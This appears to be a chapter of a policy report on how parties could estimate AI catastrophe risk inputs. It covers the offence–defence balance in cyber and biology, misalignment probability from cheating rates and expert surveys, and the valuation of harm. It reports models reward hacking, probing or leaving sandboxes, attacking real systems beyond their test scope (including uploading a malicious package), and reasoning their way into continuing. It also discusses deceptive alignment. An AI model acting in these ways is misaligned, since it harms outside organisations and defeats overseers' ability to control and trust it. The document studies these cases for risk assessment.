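
A dangerous failure that gets past the safeguards may not end in catastrophe, because defenders outside the AI system can block the attack or limit the damage. The offence–defence term, d, is the chance that they fail. The evidence about d comes from military theory, records of software flaws and trials with volunteers, but none of it measures d directly.

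### A disputed idea

The offence–defence balance is, roughly, how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Political scientists first used the idea to explain wars over territory. In 1978, Robert Jervis argued that states feel more threatened by each other when attacking is easier, and so have more reason to strike first. He described the balance both by how much an attacker's spending achieves compared with a defender's and by how much a state gains from moving first. In 1984, Jack Levy objected that writers used the term for so many different things that it was too vague to support a theory.

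In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3. They treated the advantage of moving first separately.

A ratio of 3 can't be used directly as d in a risk model, because it doesn't show whether the attacker has $3 million. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) suggest a second measure that is closer to d, namely how well an attacker can expect to do at a given ratio of the two sides' spending. They also point out that either measure can change as both sides spend more.

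*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings of the term, including the extent of the damage and the ease of coercing an opponent. It questions how useful it is to ask which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is reasonable advice for someone funding security research, but a panel deciding whether to allow a project still needs a value for d.

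### Why more spending can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that when both sides invest more, attackers often benefit at first and defenders benefit later. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because attackers can go round it. Doubling its length closes the gap and more than doubles its value.

Their model of cyberattacks works the same way. Both sides search the same software for flaws, and the attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender has missed. The expected number of usable flaws is the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender misses. If the software has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 10 × 0.9 = 9 usable flaws.

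In the model, a flaw is useless to attackers once the defender finds it. In practice, the defender also has to fix it. The last column of this table shows the results when the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
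| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws, and does worse as both sides find more. If defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, better tools on both sides keep helping the attacker. The later shift towards defence therefore depends on how fast defenders repair software as well as how well they search it.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender. But *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a different model, in which a defender's early advantage can shrink as the defender invests more in AI. The attacker's AI wears down the defender's AI, so it has more effect when the defender has more AI.

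Many organisations may never invest enough in defence to benefit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) distinguishes "leading-edge" organisations, such as large technology companies, which can be expected to pay for good defences, from "trailing-edge" ones, which can't be expected to. The balance could shift towards defence for a browser maker and towards attack for a small hospital in the same year.

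### Why one value for all of AI means little

The argument about spending doesn't apply everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the shift towards defence may happen with drone swarms but probably not with missile defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that biotechnology may favour attack even when the defender has better AI, because a tool that helps design something harmful may not help find a cure.

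A single d is therefore a weighted average across domains. Suppose d is 0.2 for cyberattacks and 0.8 for biological attacks. If 90% of dangerous failures would be cyberattacks, the average is 0.26, and with the other inputs at their middle values the reference model gives a risk of 0.52%. If the split is even, d is 0.5 and the risk is 1%. A party could nearly halve the estimate by changing the weights, without disputing the value of d for either domain.

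The mix also lets a developer lower d for its own project alone by saying that its system is weak at biology. The panel should ask for a separate d for each domain and test results to support the weights.

### More flaws, and two ways to read them

Cyber is the best-measured domain because several organisations publish lists of software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could use, each with a CVE ("common vulnerabilities and exposures") number. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new vulnerabilities that year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

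Attackers use only about 1.4% of these flaws, a share that VulnCheck describes as stable (Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026)). A frontrunner could cite the stable share as evidence that defence is holding. A laggard could reply that the number of flaws attackers use has more than doubled, from about 674 (1.4% of 48,150) to about 1,403 (1.4% of 100,222).

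Direct counts of exploited flaws show a smaller rise, or none. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) gives VulnCheck's 2025 total, and the magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) gives VulnCheck's half-year count. Google's figures are in the magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) covers the US government's catalogue.

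| Count of exploited flaws | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government catalogue, to July | Not stated | Not stated | No rise |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | 884 in the full year | Nearly 500 in six months | About 13% faster |
| VulnCheck, to mid-November | 884 in the full year | 1,363 | 54% more, with six weeks left |
| Google, monthly average to September | 10.5 | 18 | 71% more |
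| 1.4% of all recorded flaws | 674 | 1,403 | 108% more |

The bottom row is the least reliable, because VulnCheck's 884 is about 1.8% of the flaws recorded in 2025. The true share may have fallen, or VulnCheck may have changed what it counts. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, deliberately avoids dividing one count by the other. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of recorded flaws even if attackers do nothing differently. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) also reports that some organisations have been entering old flaws into their records.

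The comparison also depends on the date of the figures. A party that quotes the July figures can truthfully report almost no change. But if VulnCheck used the same rules throughout, the pace rose from about 83 exploited flaws a month in the first half of the year to about 195 a month since. The best reading of all these counts is that attackers are exploiting more flaws than in 2025, but that exploitation has risen much less than discovery.

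Other evidence favours defence. Business Standard reported that Google's staff found 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one Chrome update. In the first half of the year, attackers used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck traced to AI, about the same share as for other flaws. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concluded that frontier models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

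Speed favours attack. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The company Recorded Future reports that the average fell from 72 hours to 24. The two must be measuring different things, but both found a large drop. Google thinks most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that were already public, possibly because attackers use AI to study the published fixes. If so, publishing a fix protects organisations that install it quickly but exposes those that don't.

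### Flaws that nobody has fixed

Defenders can find flaws much faster than they can deal with them. By the middle of the year, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in other organisations' software, but only 126 had led to published CVE numbers. By 9 November, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs. The gap shows how much checking and repair may remain after AI has searched for flaws. It doesn't measure how many flaws are unfixed, because some findings may be duplicates or false alarms, and developers can fix a flaw without publishing it.

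Developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, are fixing nearly 2,000 numbered flaws per release, up from about 500. One maintainer described the team as "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026). Many of the flaw reports produced with AI describe trivial or nonexistent flaws, but someone has to read them all. Mozilla, which had engineers and a testing system ready, found and fixed 271 bugs for one version of its Firefox browser.

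Some flaws will never be fixed. Clubic reports that the manufacturer of a controller for supermarket refrigerators stopped issuing fixes in March. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the controller, one of which lets an attacker take full control without a password, and recorded the first attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US database. French investigators had also found these controllers among the equipment compromised when refrigerators at about 700 supermarkets were sabotaged, but VulnCheck sees no link between the sabotage and the attacks it recorded.

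### What SaferAI's cyber models leave out

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much harm AI adds, which counting flaws doesn't show. They used SaferAI's method to model nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's fake invoices to espionage by a leading state. Each model gives an expected annual loss in dollars.

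The data for the no-AI baselines came mostly from the two or three years before attackers used AI widely, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. Attackers and victims both hide much of what happens, and sources often gave very different values for the same statistic.

The team approached 43 experts to estimate what AI adds, and nine agreed. These experts covered only one of the nine models, which is of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, where criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. That model alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, in two rounds. For the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce the estimates while playing five different experts, and one human checked them for implausible values.

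AI at the level of the best systems in 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine models. Losses from amateur phishing, which tricks people with fake messages, rose most. Losses rose further when the team assumed an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. No single factor, such as the number of attackers or the chance of success, explained most of the increase across the models.

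Losses fell in the models of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies. One possible reason, based on Claude's explanations, is that clumsy AI tools slow skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that Claude often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average regardless of AI's real effect. On the one model that both Claude and human experts estimated, the experts expected much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Claude's results for the other eight models may therefore be too low.

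The models provide little evidence about whether attack or defence has the advantage, because they hold defence fixed. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' use of AI because they thought attackers were likely to adopt it faster. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks and makes each one 50% more likely to succeed, so losses triple. If defenders' AI then cut the success rate by two-thirds, losses would return to their original level. Murray and colleagues also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and a party that used the figures as evidence for a high d would be presenting an assumption about defence as a finding.

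### Biology, where there is much less to count

Nobody publishes a monthly list of attempted biological attacks. In their paper on the general method, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose. By the 3/n rule used for safeguards, fifty years without a catastrophic attack would rule out only yearly chances above about 6%, and a 6% yearly chance is a 46% chance over a decade. Almost all of those years also came before capable AI.

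Controlled studies have tested whether AI helps people with little expertise. In early 2024, the research organisation RAND reported that teams writing plans for a hypothetical attack did no better with a chatbot than with the internet alone. In an OpenAI trial with 100 biologists and students, answers were slightly more accurate with AI, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

In mid-2025, a larger trial by the research group Active Site gave 153 novices several weeks of harmless laboratory work. About 5% of those with AI (roughly four people) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet (roughly five). With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed an effect that doubled or halved the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

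These results are weak evidence of safety today, because the models tested are well behind current ones. Real attackers might also have more time, more skill and stronger motives than the volunteers, but they would have to obtain materials and avoid the police. The studies tested only the attacker's side, but d depends just as much on how quickly health authorities would detect an outbreak or produce a vaccine.

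In the reference model, d concerns a misaligned AI system acting on its own, which adds another difficulty. A system that could direct experts or run laboratory equipment might not be limited by what a novice can do, while one that had to recruit people might face obstacles that a human attacker wouldn't. Neither the laboratory trials nor the cyber models tested these possibilities.

Experts tend to think that attack has the advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A single study is weak evidence for setting the value of a model input. The report also leaves open how to shift the balance towards defence.

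### How a party can choose the value

Most of the room for tuning d comes from four choices, each of which a party can defend.

| Choice | Pushes d down | Pushes d up |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Cyberattacks on well-defended companies | Biology, or organisations with weak defences |
| Period | Ten years, by when defenders may have fixed most old flaws | The next two years |
| Defensive adoption | Defenders use new AI as soon as attackers do | Attackers adopt it first |
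| Statistic | The share of flaws that attackers exploit | The number they exploit |

A frontrunner seeking approval would choose from the middle column, and a laggard trying to stop it would choose from the right-hand column. The frontrunner would also choose from the right-hand column when asking its legislature for a larger cyber-defence budget.

Changing the assumed speed at which defenders install fixes can reverse which side has the advantage, even if the AI stays the same. Suppose a hospital installs each fix 100 days after a flaw becomes public. In 2025, the median time to first use was 120 days, so the hospital would have been in time for more than half of the flaws that attackers exploited. If the median were 80 days, it would be too late for more than half. A party that assumes defenders will keep up should have to show how quickly ordinary organisations install fixes now, because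 evidence from Google or Mozilla is a poor guide to hospitals.

A long period doesn't always favour defence. Even if defenders are better protected by the tenth year, they still have to survive the first two, so a party that submits a ten-year average should also give the value for each year.

### Grade

| Question | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure it now? | Partly: several organisations count exploited flaws, but their trends differ | No: there are few data on attack or defence |
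| Can an outsider measure it? | Partly: the catalogues are public, but victims hide many attacks | Partly: outsiders can test how much AI helps people, but not a real attack |
| Does the measurement concern the quantity in the model? | No: an exploited flaw is a long way from a catastrophe | No: the trials test novices on harmless tasks |
| Would a false value come to light in time? | Partly: monthly counts would show a trend, but a catastrophic attack could come first | No: the first clear evidence might be an attack |

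For cyber, an examiner can reject a claim that exploitation has stayed flat through 2026, or that it has risen as fast as discovery. The data don't show whether d is 0.1 or 0.5, because no catastrophic cyberattack has happened and someone has to judge how ordinary attacks relate to a catastrophic one. The panel can still ask each party to predict how many flaws will be exploited over the next six months, using the same assumptions about defence that the party used for d. In biology, d is a free input, and a low value based on trials with novices deserves no more weight than a high value based on a single study.

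## The probability that an AI system is misaligned

The offence–defence term matters only if a dangerous failure happens, and that depends on p, the misalignment probability. A risk model covering several years needs an estimate of how often future, more capable systems will be dangerously misaligned. Researchers can't count that, although they can count how often today's models misbehave in tests. A party can exploit the difference by presenting a test result as if it were p.

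### How often today's models cheat

Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures it across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

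Cheating rates differ between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 was the most honest model tested on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, but still scored 11%, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's tracker. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1% in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) 475 hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that the institute treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating.

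The wording of an instruction can affect how often an AI system cheats, and an instruction meant to discourage cheating sometimes increases it. On one test described in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended.

### When Claude models attacked real systems

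Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test required the model to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts said there was no internet access, but an outside partner had made a set-up mistake that left the models connected. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

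Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the set-up kept it running.

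In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, after studying the transcripts more closely, it called the behaviour misaligned. It identified recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

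Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that its target was real but assumed the exercise permitted the attack. In replays of the incident, it acted against the target about 69% of the time. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a more forceful instruction cut it to zero.

Anthropic considers the incidents serious, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. An examiner should want a second opinion, because Anthropic is judging its own products and cites the incidents to support its case for pacing AI development. METR has agreed to investigate, with access to confidential information.

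Models from OpenAI and Meta also attacked outside systems in 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*. These attacks weaken critics' grounds for dismissing earlier warnings, which came from contrived simulations. However, many of the models involved had their usual guardrails switched off.

### Why a cheating rate is not p

After the incidents, Anthropic tested its models in simulations of several situations. In one, the model could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted targets. In another, it could finish its task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The third imitated parts of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

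| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

A party could truthfully report that Mythos 5 misbehaves in 82%, 59% or 0% of runs. The 82% comes from a scenario in which an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often ordinary use creates similar conditions. The party could also quote Anthropic's original review, in which Anthropic found three incidents involving six of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That review covered runs in which Anthropic believed a Claude model could have got online, though it missed some of them.

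Models may also behave differently in tests and in use. In every run of the hacking exercise that ended in severe harm, the model had written, correctly, that its situation was fake in some way. A model might do things in a simulation that it would never do in reality, but Mythos 5 gave the same justification on the real internet, where it was wrong.

The bigger obstacle is that a cheating rate is a share of runs, while p is the chance that a system has aims that could lead to grave harm. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would cheat 8,000 times in a million runs, perhaps without hurting anyone, and could still be less dangerous than one that never cheated in tests because it recognised them. No formula converts the cheating rate into p or the reverse, and a party that claims to have one should have to show that it has made correct predictions.

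### What experts estimate

For future systems, most parties will rely on expert opinion. The best-known survey, from 2023, covered 2,778 AI researchers, who answered differently worded questions about the risk of extinction. Among the 1,321 who gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience at that event, a talk on the subject at Harvard, gave a median of around 50% on a slightly modified version of the question. They had chosen to attend, so their answers mainly show how much the choice of respondents matters.

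In May and June 2026, a newer panel of experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a median of 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A party can therefore change its estimate fivefold by choosing a scenario for progress, which the timelines input, h, should already cover.

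Another group of experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that the experts gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody acts to reduce them. The highest figure was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities", according to PPC Land. But that category includes people misusing AI as well as misaligned systems, and a financial loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe.

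| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | To 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | To 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Experts on 24 risks, 2026 | Over a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or a comparable harm to society | Five years | 21.5% for the highest risk |

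A party that wanted a low figure could also cite a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers, described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* When asked an open question about what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the other surveys, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and worry more about harms that are already happening.

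Asking AI models doesn't provide an independent check. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question. The answers centred on about 10%, and almost all the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause. The models learned from text that includes the human debate, so their agreement may only reflect what people have written.

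These figures estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which already allows for timelines, safeguards and defences, so none of them is a value for p. In the reference model's middle case, those three terms multiply to 0.05 (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). A 5% risk of catastrophe would require a p of 100%, and no value of p could produce a 10% risk. Anyone who accepts the 10% must therefore also reject at least one of the other middle values. If a party entered the survey's 5% as p, the model would give a risk of 0.25%, a twentieth of what the researchers estimated.

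### A debate that moved almost nobody

The largest disagreement comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's debate between AI sceptics and people concerned about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median sceptic initially gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 25%, which is 250 times as high.

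Each group had 11 members. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The organisers chose the groups because they disagreed, so the 250-fold gap doesn't measure how much experts disagree in general.

The debate ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. By the end each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the median forecasts had moved only to 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group, still about 170 times higher. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed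 this to the attention that AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

This was the institute's second attempt. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that specialists and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

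In the 2023 debate, the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Dividing each group's probability of catastrophe by its figure gives the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. The groups disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. So timelines explain little of the gap between their catastrophe estimates if h refers to AI that does most jobs well, but much more if it refers to AI that displaces humans in this way.

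A shared threshold might still be possible. Many of the sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one argued that a 1% risk and a 25% risk warrant the same policy. If governments set the limit at 0.1%, both groups' final estimates would exceed it. If they set it at 1%, the result would depend on which group's estimate they used.

### How 15% became the number

The race model described earlier assumes that a state which races to superintelligence and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A footnote by Roussel and colleagues explains where the figure comes from. It cites three findings:

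- Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%.
- Between 38% and 51.4% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control.
- Earlier surveys put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

The footnote then presents 15% as an evidence-based estimate of the risk of catastrophe. It gives no calculation, and the three findings can't be averaged because they measure different things. The range of 38% to 51.4% is the share of researchers who gave an answer of at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. For at least one wording, that share was over half, so the median answer was 10% or more. The same survey can therefore support an estimate of 5% or 10%. A "bad outcome" could also be much milder than losing control of a superintelligence.

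Roussel and colleagues' 15% is a reasonable guess, and nothing suggests they chose it in bad faith, but they could have cited the same sources for 5%, 10% or 31%. Their formulas give the following results for each figure, assuming two equally capable states and the same settings as before. The cost of lost control is again expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

| Chance that a racing winner loses control | Each state pauses if it trusts the other to, at a cost above | Each state pauses whatever the other does, at a cost above |
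|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 31% | 0.5 | 22.6 |

A higher risk makes a pause easier between states that trust each other and harder between states that don't. This happens because the model uses one number to set how much giving up safety raises both a racing state's risk of losing control and its chance of winning. Against a rival that pauses, its chance of winning is 62% in the top row and 96% in the bottom row. An examiner who checked only whether 15% was a plausible estimate of danger would miss its effect on the chance of winning.

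### Reasons to expect misalignment

The theoretical case for misalignment is that training rewards behaviour that scores well, and many different aims could produce the same scores. A system might learn to do what its developers want or to get high scores by any available means, and test results alone don't show which.

Whatever a system's aim, having more resources and avoiding shutdown would usually help to achieve it. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It would also give a misaligned system a reason to behave well until it was powerful enough to stop cooperating, a strategy called deceptive alignment. The concerned group in the 2023 debate added the historical comparison that the arrival of humans drove large mammals to extinction on most continents.

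There is some evidence that small faults in training can grow into serious ones. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in conditions that encouraged reward hacking. That version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's released models did.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "power would be useful" to "the system will seek power". That step holds only if the system cares about distant outcomes and accepts few limits on how it reaches them. In the 2026 incidents, the models went much too far in pursuing narrow tasks, but they didn't seek power for later use. Sceptics in the debate also doubted that anyone can forecast from arguments with many theoretical steps.

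### Reasons to expect gradual correction

The opposing case is that developers will see misalignment in weaker systems and fix it before it becomes catastrophic. Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in the simulated hacking exercise much less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that it could reduce biased reasoning by adding training exercises, such as ones that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. On a ten-point scale where lower is better, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

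AISI has so far found no clear trend between how capable models are and how much they cheat. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes some agents that deceived users, but none effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Some forecasters in the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

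But correction has been uneven. In the hacking exercise, the rate of severe harm rose from 22% for Opus 4.7 to 39% for Opus 4.8 and 82% for Mythos 5 before it fell. Anthropic had early versions of the helpful training exercises ready for Mythos 5 but left them out, partly because employees found the model more usable without them. It now calls that decision a mistake. Its pre-release tests had not shown misalignment this severe.

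The 2026 evidence supports the optimists about failures that developers can see. It is much weaker evidence about whether a system is hiding its aims, because visible misbehaviour would also fall if it were.

### What would change each side's mind

In the 2023 debate, sceptics said they would change their views in response to real demonstrations, such as AI systems seeking power harmfully or the development of new lethal technologies. The concerned participants gave more weight to progress in alignment research. Neither group would have changed its views much in response to economic growth from AI or many common measures of AI capability.

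One question that mattered to both the sceptics and the concerned was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried. The concerned would be reassured if there were no such finding, because AI would have improved for years without showing those abilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how far the answer to a good question might change people's estimates. A concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks there is a one-in-five chance of reassuring news. The estimate falls to 6.2% with that news and rises to 29.7% without it. A sceptic who starts at 1% and sees a one-in-five chance of alarming news would move to 3.4% with that news and 0.4% without it. Even if the concerned participant received the reassuring news and the sceptic the alarming news, the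 concerned participant's estimate would still be almost twice the sceptic's.

The incidents of 2026 partly meet the sceptics' standard, since the attacks were real and nobody had asked for them. However, METR judges that agents are still far from able to keep a rogue copy running against a determined effort to shut it down. A sceptic could reasonably raise p a little, and a concerned participant could leave it unchanged. A party that had said real incidents would change its mind would find it harder to justify submitting exactly the same figure.

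### What developers know about unreleased models

Outsiders often can't test the systems most relevant to p. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

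An examiner can't derive p from the report, because it gives no failure rates and employees may generalise from a few alarming cases. The report does show where better evidence exists. If a developer submits a low p, the panel should ask for its internal test results, its staff's estimates, and an explanation of any gap between those and the submitted value.

Official testers don't always have enough access to check a developer's claims about its safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

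Developers may also hold evidence that they haven't noticed. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's models misbehaved on the company's servers for two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic found its earliest incident, from January, only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. A developer that says it knows of no serious incidents should have to say how thoroughly it looked.

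### Grade

| Question | Misbehaviour of present models | Dangerous misalignment of future systems (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure it now? | Yes, on a specified test | No: the systems don't exist yet |
| Can an outsider measure it? | Partly: anyone with access can test public models, but developers control access to unreleased ones | No |
| Does the measurement concern the quantity in the model? | No: cheating on a task is a long way from having dangerous aims | No: surveys measure opinion, mostly about catastrophe as a whole |
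| Would a false value come to light in time? | Partly: other testers can repeat the test, but models may act differently in use | Partly: smaller failures may come first, unless the system hides its aims |

Evidence leaves states free to choose the misalignment probability, p, from a wide range. It can refute claims that current models never act against their developers' intentions, or that training has no effect on how often they do, but it can't show whether p for a much more capable system is 2% or 60%. The average of an expert panel's estimates would depend mostly on which experts were invited.

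## The value put on the harm

Two governments can agree on exactly how many people would die, and when, and still disagree about severity, L, because L depends on the value each puts on that harm. No amount of experience with advanced systems would settle that disagreement, though enough of it could in principle settle a dispute about misalignment.

### Five choices inside one number

A government that puts a value on a catastrophe has to answer five questions:

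- Do everyone's deaths count, or only those of its own citizens?
- How much is it worth paying to prevent one death?
- How much less does a harm count if it comes later?
- Do people who would never be born count?
- How large does a harm have to be before it is a catastrophe?

A panel needs all five answers if it weighs a project's benefits against its expected harm, R × L. If it only compares R with a risk threshold, it doesn't need a price for a life, but it still has to define the catastrophe, because R is the probability of that event.

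Economists usually price a death by asking what people would pay to avoid a small risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to reduce their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $1 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million. The example comes from *The Use of Average Damages*, part of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

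Discounting reduces the weight of later harms by a fixed percentage a year. At a rate r, a harm t years away keeps 1 ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ of its weight. A loss 50 years away keeps 37% of its weight at 2% and 3.4% at 7%, an 11-fold difference. US federal guidance has recommended both rates within the past 25 years.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people in 50 years' time, spread evenly across the world, and everyone agrees to value each life at $10 million. The undiscounted loss is $100 trillion.

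| Whose deaths count | Value today at 2% | Value today at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $37 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Only those in a state with 1% of the world's people | $370 billion | $34 billion |

The highest value is about 1,100 times the lowest, with no fact in dispute.

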